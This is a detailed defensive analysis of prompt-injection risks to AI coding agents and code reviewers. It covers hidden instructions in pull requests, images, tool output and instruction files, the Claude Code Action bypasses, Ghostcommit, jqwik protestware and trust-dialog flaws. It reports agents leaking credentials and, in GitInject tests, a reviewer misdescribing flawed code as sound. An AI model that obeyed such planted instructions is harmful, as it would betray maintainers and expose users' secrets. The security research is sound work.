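They also found that the account that posted an item often doesn't show who wrote the hidden text in it. Projects often supply a template for pull requests, with guidance in HTML comments, and GitHub copies the template into each new description. In 60% of the 13,141 items that two rounds of automated classification had kept, all the hidden text came from the repository's own templates. If the library has such a template, the description of the date fix contains text from both the maintainers and the contributor. A filter that treats the whole description as the contributor's will remove the maintainers' guidance,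 and one that accepts any text in the template's format will also accept text from anyone who copies that format.

Attackers can also hide text in images. Many AI services shrink a large image before the model receives it, and an attacker can prepare one in which text appears only after the resizing. Daily Security Review's *Image-Scaling Prompt Injection Exposes Hidden Risks in AI Systems* attributes this finding to the security company Trail of Bits, which advises operators to limit image dimensions or show users exactly what the model will receive. A maintainer who looks at a screenshot in a bug report may not see the same image that the model receives.

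### Material that arrives during the run

Nobody can review dependencies, web pages or tool output by reading the pull request. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration of this by Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network, a security research team. The repository contained normal-looking setup instructions and no malicious code. An AI agent that followed the instructions ran into an error, took the recommended step to recover, and so fetched and executed content from a source the attacker controlled. This gave the attacker access to the machine with the developer's permissions.

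The harmful part was not in the repository when anyone could have inspected it, so a human reviewer, a static analyser and the agent itself would all have found nothing there. The error message also helped the attack. The attacker had written the package that produced it, but because the message came from a program on the developer's own machine, it looked like neutral information about what went wrong.

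The writer of a tool's output is whoever wrote the code or data that the tool worked on. When the library's review job runs the test suite on the date fix, the contributor can control the text of every failure message from the tests they changed. When the job lists the files in a folder, the contributor chose the names of any files they added. Output from a tool the maintainers trust can therefore consist entirely of a stranger's text.

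The Mozilla team recommends that agents show what a command will execute, since the command itself may reveal little. This could help on a developer's laptop if the developer reads the explanation. The library's job runs unattended, so its maintainers would have to restrict which addresses the runner can contact.

### Why author checks fail

Once the table is filled in, an obvious next step is to let the job act only on text from people the maintainers trust. This requires reliably identifying who wrote the text, but several of the names attached to a pull request are easy to fake.

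The author name on each commit comes from settings on the committer's computer. *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* (Holtgrave, 2025) distinguishes this data from actions GitHub has authenticated, such as opening a pull request while logged in. An attacker can name an established contributor as author or co-author of a malicious commit in the hope of a more lenient review. An AI reviewer that sees a maintainer's name in the commit history could also be too lenient.

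Developers can attach a cryptographic signature to a commit to prove who made it, but few do. Vanderbilt University's *Who's pushing the code* (2025) summarises a study in which most participants knew little about impersonation and became much more concerned after a demonstration. The researchers also examined 12.5 million commits and found impersonation hard to detect, because GitHub treats it the same way as normal collaboration. One person's commits routinely arrive through another's account, for instance when a maintainer merges a contributor's work.

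The account that opened the pull request is better evidence, because GitHub has authenticated it. However, neither its age nor its standing shows that it is safe. For the 35 attacks whose author's account still existed, Nakibly and Babo found a median account age of 2.8 years at posting, and only two came from an account less than a month old. GitHub also labels each author's relationship to the repository, but it lists members of an organisation as contributors if they keep their membership private. A rule that accepts only members would therefore reject some maintainers, while one that accepts contributors would let in many people without write access.

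An account can also post text that someone else wrote. Nakibly and Babo describe a small game bot that files its users' feature requests as GitHub issues, which a coding agent then implements. One user's request contained a hidden instruction to give that user a secret advantage. Checking the account that filed the issue would have meant checking the bot, not the user who wrote the request.

### The Claude Code Action permission flaw

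By default, Anthropic's Claude Code Action is supposed to stop unless the user who triggered it has write access. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a way around that check. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reported the bypass to Anthropic on 12 January 2026 and published the details on 1 June.

The flaw involved GitHub Apps, which are programs with their own identities on GitHub. An owner normally installs an app on a repository and grants it permissions, as CodeRabbit's customers did. The action checked the permissions of human users but let every app through. GitHub lets an app open issues and pull requests on any public repository, as any user can, even if nobody has installed the app there, so an app's activity doesn't show that an administrator approved it. An outsider whom the check would have stopped under an ordinary account could register an app, install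 it on their own repository, and use it to open an issue on the target.

The action has two modes. The one that responds when someone mentions Claude had a further check that the account belonged to a human. The one that runs a fixed task whenever an event occurs lacked this check, so only that mode was vulnerable.

Anthropic used the vulnerable mode in its own repositories to sort new issues. RyotaK found that an issue could steer the model into revealing the job's credentials, and that an attacker could exchange these for a token with write access to the code, issues and workflow files. The action's own repository had a similar job, so an attacker could have changed the code that every project using the action would run.

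Four days after the report, Anthropic closed the gap by adding the human-account check to the second mode, so apps can no longer trigger the action by default. Projects that want one of their own apps to start a review still need a way to identify that particular app, and they should check its permissions on the repository.

### The edit after the check

RyotaK also found a flaw that attackers could exploit even when the action checked the author's permission correctly. When someone with write access opened an issue and mentioned Claude, the action confirmed that person's permission, and the model fetched the issue's text a little later. If an attacker edited the issue in between, the model read the attacker's text as though the trusted person had written it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks something and relies on it later, when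 it may have changed.

An outsider can't normally edit a maintainer's issue, so the attacker first needed a token with permission to write to issues, which a different job could supply. Anthropic's published example for sorting issues gave its job that permission and let any user trigger it, through a setting that the company's own documentation marked as risky. The job also posted a public summary of its work. An attacker could open an issue that led the model to include the job's token in the summary, then use the token to edit a trusted person's issue before the more powerful job fetched it.

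Anthropic's documentation had given an issue-sorting job with only this permission as an example of acceptably limited access. An inventory that covers both jobs shows that the permission allows more than changing labels. A job that can edit issues can also rewrite the other job's input after the author check.

Anthropic fixed this by making the action ignore issues and comments edited after the event that triggered it. It also switched off the public summary by default. A minor drawback of the first fix is that the action may ignore a maintainer's whole comment if they correct a typo just after posting. According to RyotaK's timeline, the fixes took longer than the one for apps, with several rounds of repairs and new bypasses between February and April. RyotaK still advises against opening such a job to all users, even with narrow permissions.

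A correct and timely check still covers only the person who triggered the run. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports a case in which a user assigned an issue to GitHub's Copilot agent without knowing that a stranger had hidden instructions in it. A check on the user's permissions would have passed, because the user was entitled to assign the issue. A similar situation arises when a maintainer comments to ask the library's hosted app to review a pull request from a fork. The comment shows that a trusted person wanted the review, but the contributor wrote nearly everything the app will read.

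### From one agent to the next

When the review job repeats a contributor's description in a comment and the hosted app reads that comment, the contributor's text reaches the app through the account of the maintainers' own job. Text can also pass from one run to the next through a notes file, a saved search index, or a task list. For all such material, the inventory lists as writers everyone whose text the earlier agent read, regardless of which account saved it.

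Many projects now deliberately pass messages between agents. Two thirds of the AI-directed hidden texts that Nakibly and Babo found were notes from a project to its own agents. In one project, an agent claims a task by posting a hidden marker, waits a few seconds, and rereads the thread to check whether another agent claimed it first. Between June and September 2026, the rate of such notes rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and pull requests. People inside the project wrote 94% of the notes.

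These markers are plain text, so anyone who can comment can copy them. Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers, in ten projects, that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check, which are the ones an attacker would most want to imitate. Forgery is a plausible risk, but they saw no attack that copied a marker a project used, and they did not examine whether the programs that read the markers verify who posted them. They recommend accepting markers only from the project's own bots and trusted accounts, and recording permissions in something only maintainers can set, such as a label or a check status.

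New agents can also read old text. When Nakibly and Babo looked again on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with the hidden text intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed. People treat a closed issue as finished, but an agent searching for similar bug reports can still read it. Only one of the targeted projects had deleted the item containing the attack.

Ghostcommit, a July 2026 demonstration by an academic team called the ASSET Research Group, shows what can happen when one tool reviews a file and a different tool acts on it. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes an attacker who submits a pull request with an image that contains written instructions, along with an instruction file that refers to the image. Once the project has accepted the change, a coding agent working on a later task reads the instruction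 file, opens the image and follows the instructions in it. The group built the demonstration to make the agent leak passwords and keys from the developer's project.

The group also tried a version in which the request for the secrets was written as plain text in the pull request. Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents* reports that two AI reviewers, Cursor's Bugbot and CodeRabbit, marked that version as a severe problem before the merge. When the instructions were in an image, an AI reviewer that examined only text found nothing suspicious and approved the pull request without reading the image.

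Results depended heavily on which product ran the later task. *AI Security Incident Case*, from the security company NSFOCUS, reports that Cursor and Google's Antigravity leaked secrets with several models, while Claude Code refused even with a model that had leaked them in another product. It concludes that the design of these products matters more than the training of the model. Running the same model in different products is a good way to isolate the effect of the harness, which was large here. The comparison covers only one attack and a handful of products, so it doesn't establish a general ranking.

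Ghostcommit adds to the library's inventory the question of who will read each file next. The review job may ignore images, so the maintainers might leave them out of its table. But a maintainer may use a coding agent on a laptop that also holds the key for publishing releases, and that agent may open any image in the repository. The maintainers therefore need a table for each agent that works with the library, including those on their own machines. If a file appears in an agent's table but no reviewer has read it, a person should look at it before the merge or the agent should not open it.

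## When the repository owner can be trusted

Several rows of the library's inventory list the three maintainers as writers. The maintainers can assume their own good faith when they set up their review job, but the bank can't assume it for its scanner. An operator can decide how far to trust an owner by answering four questions about each tool.

### The four questions

1. Who chose to run the tool? Owners who install a reviewer on their own repository want it to work, so they have little reason to mislead it. An owner whose package a stranger scans may not know that the scanner exists, and may be better off if it finds nothing.

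2. Who bears the loss if someone misuses the tool? People rarely attack themselves, so an owner's files are safer to rely on when the owner would pay for the damage. Several parties can lose at once. If the library's review job leaks the publishing key, the maintainers lose control of their releases, and everyone who installs the next one may suffer for it.

3. Who has been able to write to the repository, up to the commit that the tool reads? "The owner" is shorthand for a group that changes over time, plus everyone whose work that group has merged or copied in. The answer also holds for one version only. If the bank has good grounds to trust one release and a new maintainer then joins, those grounds may not extend to the next release.

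4. What does the trust permit? The tool may read the owner's text as material to assess, obey it as guidance, or execute the owner's code.

An operator can grant any of these permissions without the others. The bank executes the library every day in its payment service, but it shouldn't let the library's instruction file guide the scanner, because it relies on the scan to decide whether the next release is fit to execute. Prompt injection also makes permission to read harder to enforce than it sounds.

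### Five cases

The answers differ a good deal between common arrangements.

| Tool and repository | Who chose to run it? | Who bears the loss? | Who could have written the files? | What the files may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's reviewer on its private repository | The company | The company | Employees, contractors, and authors of copied-in code | Guide the review; execute on a runner with few credentials |
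| The library's review job on an outside pull request | The maintainers | The maintainers and the library's users | On the base branch, the maintainers and past contributors; on the head branch, also the new contributor | Base branch: guide the review. Contributor's changes: inform it |
| A hosted app on a customer's repository | The customer | The customer, the vendor and the vendor's other customers | Anyone the customer lets in | Guide that customer's review; execute only in isolation |
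| A developer's agent on an unfamiliar repository | The developer | The developer, and often an employer | Strangers | Inform the agent, until the developer has checked more |
| A scanner on a dependency or suspected malware | The scanner's operator | The operator, and anyone who relies on the verdict | Possibly an attacker | Inform the scan |

A private company repository comes closest to deserving full trust, since the company picks the people, pays for the tool and suffers if it fails. Keeping the repository private limits who can read the files, but outsiders may still have written some of the code, because private projects contain copied-in packages and their builds download others. Employees also have different permissions. If a trainee can propose changes but can't deploy the product, and the reviewer's runner holds the deployment key, the trainee's text crosses a trust boundary inside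 the company.

In the library's review job, the maintainers' good faith justifies trusting only the base branch. It applies to the date fix only after a maintainer takes responsibility for the fix by merging it.

The vendor of a hosted review service can reasonably let a customer's instruction file guide the review, because the customer chose the review and would suffer from a bad one. The vendor's server needs more protection, because an attack on it could expose other customers' code and keys. The researcher who took over CodeRabbit's server was a customer and attacked it through a repository he owned. A vendor that offers free trials to anyone has to assume that some repository owners will attack it.

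When a developer opens an unfamiliar repository, the agent often runs on the same machine that holds the developer's passwords and other projects. Developers also tend to open a project to build or test it, which runs its code. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of task matters by planting malicious code in 20 real open-source projects and giving an AI agent ordinary programming tasks. They counted an attack as successful if a secret they had placed on the test machine reached their monitoring server.

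The main experiment consisted of 1,920 runs with OpenAI's Codex agent and GPT-5.4. Attacks succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the task was to run the tests, 24.9% when it was to install and build the project, 14.8% when it was to add a feature, and 8.6% when it was to fix a bug. The agent also gave fewer warnings when running tests than when building the project. Zhu and colleagues think that an agent pays less attention to poisoned test files when the user has explicitly asked it to run them, whereas fixing a bug requires it to inspect the code more selectively.

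Adding written security rules to the agent's guidance led it to warn users more often, but successful attacks did not clearly fall, often because the warning came after the malicious code had run. Very short, indirect requests lowered the attack success rate somewhat. The paper gives two incompatible explanations for this, that the agent did less and that it explored more, so it offers little practical guidance on how to word a request.

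Running the tests was also the riskiest task with a newer OpenAI model and with two other agents, although the overall rates varied widely. These percentages apply to a repository that is already hostile, since the attacker in the benchmark could change any file. They don't measure how likely a developer is to come across such a repository.

An operator scanning a dependency can't count on its owner to cooperate, and should assume the owner is hostile if malware is suspected. Playtech's *Experimentul care a păcălit AI-ul*, a Romanian news article that cites The Register, describes malicious files associated with the Shai-Hulud computer worm that contain comments for AI analysers. The comments have no effect on the program, but are meant to trigger a model's safety rules so that it stops before it reaches the harmful code. The report is second-hand and gives no success rate. An operator should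 still count a refused or unfinished scan as a failure and pass the package to a person, since this takes little effort. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, has also pointed out the risks of using AI agents to scan third-party libraries.

### When a trusted owner or account turns hostile

An owner who passes the test today may fail it at the next release. The best-known example is XZ Utils, a set of compression programs that many Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years, became a co-maintainer, and in early 2024 released two versions with a hidden backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it that March while investigating slow logins.

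Jia Tan may have planned the attack from the start, but for most of that time the contributions looked like ordinary volunteer work. Part of the malicious code appeared only in the packaged releases, not in the public repository, so a reviewer that read every commit would have missed it. The bank should therefore scan both the package it installs and the repository.

Other maintainers have openly turned against their users. *Protestware for coding agents* (2026) reports that in January 2022, new versions of two packages, colors and faker, ran in endless loops. Two months later, node-ipc began overwriting files on computers with Russian or Belarusian IP addresses. That spring, several other packages only displayed anti-war messages.

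The article's main subject is jqwik, a Java library that tests code against many generated inputs. It was probably the first package to address a protest to a program instead of a person. On 25 May 2026 its maintainer, Johannes Link, released version 1.10.0. During test runs, it printed an instruction telling AI agents to delete the jqwik tests and code, followed by control codes that erased the line from a terminal window. A person watching the tests there did not see the instruction, but build logs and AI agents received the full text.

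Two days later, a developer noticed the odd line in build logs after an automatic update, according to Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026). The developer took the package apart and found the code that printed it.

Link did not disguise that code. He gave the function a name that stated its purpose, and he described the message as "openly communicated resistance" to generative AI, which he considers unethical. It is less clear what he told users beforehand. Snyk reports that the release notes didn't mention the hidden behaviour at first. *Protestware for coding agents*, published three days after the release, found a line in the notes that strongly discouraged using the new version with coding agents. Link revised the notes in late May, so both accounts may be accurate.

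The damage seems to have been small. Snyk describes one documented case, in which Claude Code spotted the instruction on the first test run, refused to follow it and traced it to the package. Playtech claims that several agents obeyed and removed important files, but it names no affected project. Snyk's account is more convincing because it is more specific, but one refusal by one product doesn't show what a weaker model would do.

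The release would have passed most of the checks an operator might think to make. The legitimate owner had published it through the normal build process, so its provenance record, which shows who built a package and how, was correct. Security scanners look for signs such as network calls and changes to files, and the new code only printed text. Users had agreed to run jqwik, a testing library, but not to let it direct their agents. However, once a harness passes test output to a model, the model may follow instructions in that output.

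Gizmodo quotes one objector who said the loss would fall on the "human operator downstream" whose work the agent destroys. The operator chose to use an agent but never saw the instruction. Link later told reporters he was receiving threats and would not comment further until he had consulted a lawyer.

Version 1.10.1 contains a milder message, which tells agents not to use the library and to ignore its test results, and hides it only if the user turns that option on. This message could still distort a review, because an agent that ignores test results may miss a failing test. If the date library depended on this version for its tests, the message could reach the review job with every pull request, though neither the contributor nor the maintainers had written it. The maintainers could avoid this by pinning the exact version and reading the changes before each update, but *Protestware for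 coding agents* points out that few projects spend much time reviewing a small update to a testing library.

A stolen account can cause the same harm even when the owner has done nothing wrong. The attackers who published a malicious version of the Cline package had stolen a release token, so users received it from a source they had reason to trust. Zhu and colleagues include a compromised contributor account among the ways an attacker could poison a repository. A reviewer would see those commits coming from a familiar account that GitHub has authenticated. Provenance records help if the thief builds the package somewhere unusual, but much less if the thief uses the project's normal release process.

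### What accepting a trust dialog permits

Many coding agents now display a trust dialog when someone opens a new folder, much as Visual Studio Code does. The developer answers all four questions at once, usually without seeing any of them stated. The fourth matters most because the developer's answer may let the project start programs.

Projects can do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that supplies such tools, and a file in the project can tell the agent which servers to start. *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report by Adversa AI, which sells AI security services, examined what four command-line agents do when a user accepts the dialog. All four could immediately start the project's MCP servers, because the project's own settings can approve them in advance. The dialogs differed mainly in how much they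 disclosed.

| Agent | Does the dialog mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

A server started this way is an ordinary program with all the user's permissions. It can read login keys or the source code of other projects on the same machine and send them elsewhere. It starts before the model does anything, so a model that resists prompt injection offers no more protection than CodeRabbit's model did.

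Claude Code's dialog used to be more informative. According to Adversa AI, it included a warning that the project's MCP file could execute code and an option to trust the folder but leave MCP off. Since version 2.1, users have instead been asked whether they created or trust the project, and told that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". A careful reader would learn that code may run, but "here" suggests that the code can affect only that folder, which is wrong for an MCP server.

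Alex Polyakov, Adversa's chief technology officer, says in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that Cursor and Copilot behave like Claude Code but show different approval messages. Gemini CLI's list of server names is the most useful of these messages for deciding whether to accept, although a name may reveal little about what the server does.

Users may pay little attention to even a clear dialog. SecurityWeek compares these prompts to Chrome's security warnings, which it says almost everyone accepts, though it gives no figure. Trust is the default answer in all four agents, so a user can grant it by pressing Enter once.

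The library's review job shows no dialog, because nobody is there to answer it. Anthropic's action for GitHub workflows also turns on the project's MCP servers automatically. Adversa demonstrated the result on its own repository. A server defined there sent the contents of the runner's environment, including a secret planted for the test, to an address the researchers controlled. The action's default rule against users without write access would stop many outsiders from triggering such a run. The library's maintainers have turned off that rule, the main remaining check, so that the job can review outside contributions.

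### Acceptance that outlasts the files

A developer who accepts a trust dialog is judging the folder as it is at that moment. If the agent records only that the folder is trusted, that approval also covers later changes. If the developer then downloads an update that adds an MCP server, the agent will start the server without asking again. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* calls this the trust persistence problem and reports it in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

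The developer has answered the third question for one commit, but the agent applies that answer to every later one. A similar error in Claude Code Action let an attacker edit an issue after the permission check but before the model read it. That gap was short, whereas a folder on a laptop can stay trusted for months, during which maintainers may leave, accounts may change hands and dependencies may release new versions.

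New settings can also arrive without an update from the project. In SymJack, a later finding by Adversa, a disguised file copy writes the dangerous settings after the user has accepted the dialog, so a user who inspected the settings carefully beforehand would have found nothing wrong.

An agent could reduce this risk by keeping a fingerprint of every file that can start a program and asking the developer again when one of them changes. Developers would then be judging a particular change, which is easier than judging a whole folder. But they would see more prompts and might read each one less carefully. The list of files would also be hard to complete. Datadog Security Labs names editor tasks, environment variables, startup files and ordinary programs among the places where a project can influence what runs. It points out that a reviewer has to find all of these places, because an attacker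 needs only one.

Asking the developer to accept the folder again whenever it changed would not have helped against the setup instructions in the Mozilla demonstration either. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) point out that the command lay outside the repository, so the attacker could replace it at any time without a new commit. The folder could therefore stay exactly as it was when the developer accepted it. They advise developers to treat setup instructions in unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code, whatever their AI tool recommends.

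### Whether harm after acceptance is a product flaw

Vendors and security researchers disagree about who is responsible when a user accepts a dialog and the project then does harm. According to Adversa, Anthropic declined the TrustFall report as outside its threat model. Anthropic held that a user who accepts the dialog consents to the project's whole configuration, including its MCP servers, so a server that starts afterwards crosses no security boundary. Anthropic did consider it a violation when such servers could start before the user answered, a flaw it had fixed in October 2025.

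There is a good case for putting the trust boundary there. Developers open projects to run them, and an agent that refused to execute anything from a trusted folder would be little use. With a fixed boundary, researchers also know which behaviour counts as a bug.

Adversa accepts that Anthropic may set the boundary where it likes, but complains that users don't know what they are agreeing to. Its best evidence is how Claude Code treats two kinds of project settings. If a project's settings try to let the model use its built-in tools without asking, Claude Code shows a separate red warning, with exit as the default answer. If the settings approve an MCP server, it shows no second warning, although the server can run any program without waiting for the model. According to Adversa, Anthropic replied that the two settings act on different surfaces, and that the extra warning on one is an additional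 layer of defence, so its absence on the other doesn't mean a boundary is missing. Although that is a reason the warnings could differ, it doesn't explain why the more dangerous setting has the weaker one.

*GhostApproval*, published by the cloud security company Wiz in July 2026, concerns a later kind of approval, in which the user agrees to a particular edit. The repository contains a symbolic link, an entry that looks like a file but points to another one. This link looks like a project settings file but points to a file outside the project, such as the one that controls who can log in to the machine. An agent that follows the repository's setup instructions edits the outside file, which can give an attacker lasting access.

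Wiz found versions of this problem in six products, which failed in different ways. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf made the change first and then offered to undo it. Augment made it without asking at all. Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity asked first, but they displayed the name of the link instead of the file it led to. Claude Code's model had identified the real file in its visible reasoning, but the prompt showed the user only the harmless-looking name.

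Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed their products. The makers of Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the reports but had given no further update when Wiz published. Anthropic replied that the case was outside its threat model because the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz responds that consent requires accurate information, and adds that most of the vendors chose to fix the problem. Its table lists fixes from three of the six, with two more in progress.

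Wiz and Anthropic also disagree about when Claude Code began warning users about such links. Wiz lists version 2.1.42 as affected and says versions from 2.1.173 onwards show a warning. Anthropic told Wiz the warning had shipped in version 2.1.32, after an internal review and nine days before Wiz sent its report. Both statements could be true if the early warning missed the case Wiz tested, but neither company has said so.

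The argument from consent is weakest for the tools that acted before the user could answer. It is also weak where the prompt named the wrong file, because approving an edit to one file isn't approval to change another. TrustFall is harder to judge. Claude Code's dialog said that the agent could execute files, and the user accepted it, so the server had some form of permission. But the older dialog was clearer and let users keep MCP off, which suggests that Anthropic could inform people better without making the product much less convenient.

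An operator can't wait for this dispute to end. If a vendor's threat model leaves out harm that occurs after a user accepts the dialog, the operator has to include it in their own. The safe assumption is that accepting the dialog gives everyone who wrote the project the same power over the machine as the person who accepted it. That is too much power to give a newly downloaded project on the laptop where a maintainer keeps the library's publishing key.

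### Limits that vendors state

Vendors sometimes say which repositories their tools suit. Anthropic offers an action that has Claude look for security flaws in pull requests, and warns that it is suitable only for trusted ones. The library's maintainers could use it on each other's changes, but not on the date fix or most other outside contributions, where they probably most want a second opinion.

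The maintainers could try to make a pull request trustworthy by reading a specific commit before running the action on it. But they would have to look for text that might mislead the model as well as faults in the code, so they would do much of the review themselves before the AI reviewer started. For a small change, this may take longer than an ordinary review.

Adversa AI similarly recommends keeping Claude Code off build runners that handle untrusted pull requests and running it only on branches where people have already reviewed the commits, such as the base branch after a merge. A review after the merge can still find mistakes before the next release, but it can't help the maintainers decide whether to merge.

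On developers' machines, Codex and Claude Code warn users to open only repositories they trust. Datadog Security Labs calls this judgement hard and perhaps impossible, since a project can influence what runs in so many ways. The advice also conflicts with a common reason for using an agent, which is to find out what an unfamiliar project does. To do that, a developer can open the project on a separate machine or in a sandbox that holds no credentials, where misjudging the owner would do much less harm.

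## Instruction files that arrive with the change under review

In the library's review job, the model may take instructions from the maintainers' files on the base branch but may use the contributor's changes only as information. A harness that loads its instruction file from the contributor's branch breaks this rule before the model has read any of the change.

### What the files are for

Instruction files save a team from repeating the same instructions to an AI tool. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* gives examples that tell the company's Codex agent to run the linter before opening a pull request and to use a different test command in the payments folder. For Copilot's reviewer, GitHub suggests rules such as checking for passwords left in the code or keeping functions under 50 lines. It recommends starting with 10 to 20 specific instructions and warns that Copilot may not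 follow every one of them.

Some useful instructions tell a reviewer what to ignore. If a date library deliberately rounds seconds in an unusual way, its maintainers may be tired of reading complaints about it, and one line in the instruction file could stop these complaints. That line would suppress a finding, but it would be legitimate because it came from the maintainers.

Codex gathers its instructions once per run, before it starts work. It first reads the user's global file. It then goes from the project's top folder down to the folder it was started in, takes at most one instruction file from each, and joins them into one text of up to 32 kilobytes by default. If two files conflict, the one from the deeper folder takes precedence because it comes later in the text. These rules depend on a file's name and location, not on who wrote it.

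Codex also has a hosted reviewer, which, according to OpenAI, applies the AGENTS.md file closest to each changed file. A new AGENTS.md file in a subfolder can therefore change how Codex reviews that folder, and maintainers who watch only the main AGENTS.md file would miss it.

The harness also has to convey to the model that these files matter. Isbarov and colleagues found that Anthropic's action tells the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md, and that Google's Gemini CLI loads its equivalent, GEMINI.md, as trusted project memory.

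### How a stranger's file becomes guidance

Suppose the contributor's date fix changes two code files and adds an instruction file. The maintainers have not merged anything, so the base branch is unchanged.

The job then checks out the merge commit. Tests should run on the combined code, but this checkout also puts the contributor's instruction file where the maintainers' file would be. If the library already had an instruction file, the job gets a version with the contributor's edits.

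When the harness starts, it looks for files with certain names, finds this one and loads it as the owner's guidance. The model then reads the title, description and diff. It has some reason to treat these as a stranger's material, but the stranger's text in the instruction file has already helped define the task.

A contributor needs no write access to include an instruction file in a proposed change. The harness is designed to treat a file's presence in the folder as evidence that the owner approved it. That assumption is usually true on a maintainer's laptop, but it is false in a job that checks out unmerged changes.

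### How GitInject tested real workflows

Isbarov and colleagues first published GitInject in June 2026 and later revised it. For each run, their software created a new public repository, installed a workflow, opened a pull request or issue containing the attack, and waited for GitHub to execute the job. It then checked the outcome and deleted the repository. The attacks therefore ran with the same permissions, stored credentials and restrictions as in a real project. Simulated tests often reproduce these conditions inaccurately.

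The team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suggest possible attacks, and one of them worked in all five live runs from the repository owner's account. When the attack came from an outside account's fork, the workflow never started, because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow needs. The team dropped the attack because no outsider could have used it.

The GitHub experiments test eleven attacks on five workflows, which use agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack applies to every workflow, so the team tried 23 combinations, with five runs for each model. In 15 combinations, the attack worked against at least one model.

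Attacks through instruction files were the most reliable, succeeding in all seven combinations tested. Attacks through a description or an issue succeeded in four of twelve, excluding those that only ran up costs. One of those four made the Cline agent list the owner's private repositories in a public reply, though the agent was running GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model.

The cost attack succeeded in all four combinations tested, including those with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It used a very long description to prompt a very long reply, which cost the owner $1.11 in model fees on the Claude workflow. A run in which the model declined still cost $0.32. Because the attack has the agent continue its work, a model trained to refuse suspicious instructions has little reason to refuse.

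For most attacks, a conventional program checked the repository for evidence of success, such as a comment containing a credential. Attacks on the review itself leave no such trace, because they succeed when a warning is missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged the output for these attacks, and the team checked every reported verdict by hand. The manual check matters because Gemini was also one of the models under test.

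### The same request in two places

Two kinds of attack used instruction files. One tried to make the reviewer reveal a credential from the runner, and the other tried to change its verdict. In the second kind, the pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw, and the instruction file narrowed what the reviewer should report. Claude found the flaw when there was no instruction file, but when the file was present, Claude's comment described the faulty code as sound and raised only points unrelated to security.

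Isbarov and colleagues also tested whether the same words would work in the description. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, both kinds of attack failed in all five runs when the request was in the description and succeeded in all five when it was in CLAUDE.md.

Google's workflow gives a similar result, even though its credential is better protected. The Gemini CLI keeps its model key away from the commands that the model runs. None of the three Gemini models recovered the key when the request was in the description, but all three recovered it in every run when the same instruction was in GEMINI.md.

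Every attack in the GitHub results succeeded either five times out of five or not at all, which is unusual for language models. The outcome may have depended on the exact wording. To check, the team had another model write ten paraphrases of each request and ran each paraphrase once with Sonnet 4.5. All 20 worked in the instruction file, and all 20 failed in the description. The exact wording is therefore unlikely to explain the results for that model and those two attacks, but the team did not repeat the check on other models.

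The comparison doesn't isolate a single cause, because text in an instruction file reaches the model earlier than a description does and has different words around it. This makes little difference to an operator, since the harness controls both the timing and the surrounding words, and a contributor who uses the file gets both.

### Results by model

The table shows how many attacks succeeded against each model, excluding the cost attack and the Cline workflow. The OpenAI models have fewer attacks in the first column because the Codex workflow does not handle issues.

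| Model | Request in a description or issue | Request in an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

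Six of the nine models resisted every request in a description or issue, but four of those six followed both kinds of request in an instruction file. A team that tested its reviewer only with hostile descriptions would have judged GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 safe.

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest models that the study tested from Anthropic and OpenAI, resisted both channels. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed every request in GEMINI.md, so the problem may not be going away by itself.

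### What the model decides and what the harness decides

The harness decides which instruction files to load, from which branch, and with how much authority. The model then decides whether to comply.

The channel and the model both affected the results. In the same Claude workflow, Sonnet 4.5 followed a request in CLAUDE.md that it had ignored in the description, while Opus 4.7 refused to follow the same file. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 show the same pattern in the Codex workflow.

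Isbarov and colleagues mostly blame the harness. They argue that if it loads instruction files from the same untrusted place as the code under review, no amount of training can make a model reliably distinguish a project's real preferences from malicious ones. This overstates their own results. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted in all 20 of their instruction-file runs, while older models from the same companies complied every time in the same workflows, so something about the newer models made a large difference.

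The revised paper says that its results don't separate the effect of general capability from that of training or the design of the system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions to the model). It also says that two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend. It draws the more modest conclusion that a defender can't assume the next model will close this channel of attack, which the evidence supports.

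Model refusal is also likely to have a limit here. A model can learn to reject a request to publish a credential, because hardly any honest project would make one. A request not to report the rounding of seconds is harder to judge. The maintainers might write it to save time, but a contributor might write the same sentence to hide a fault in the date fix. Since the wording is identical, the model needs information about where the request came from.

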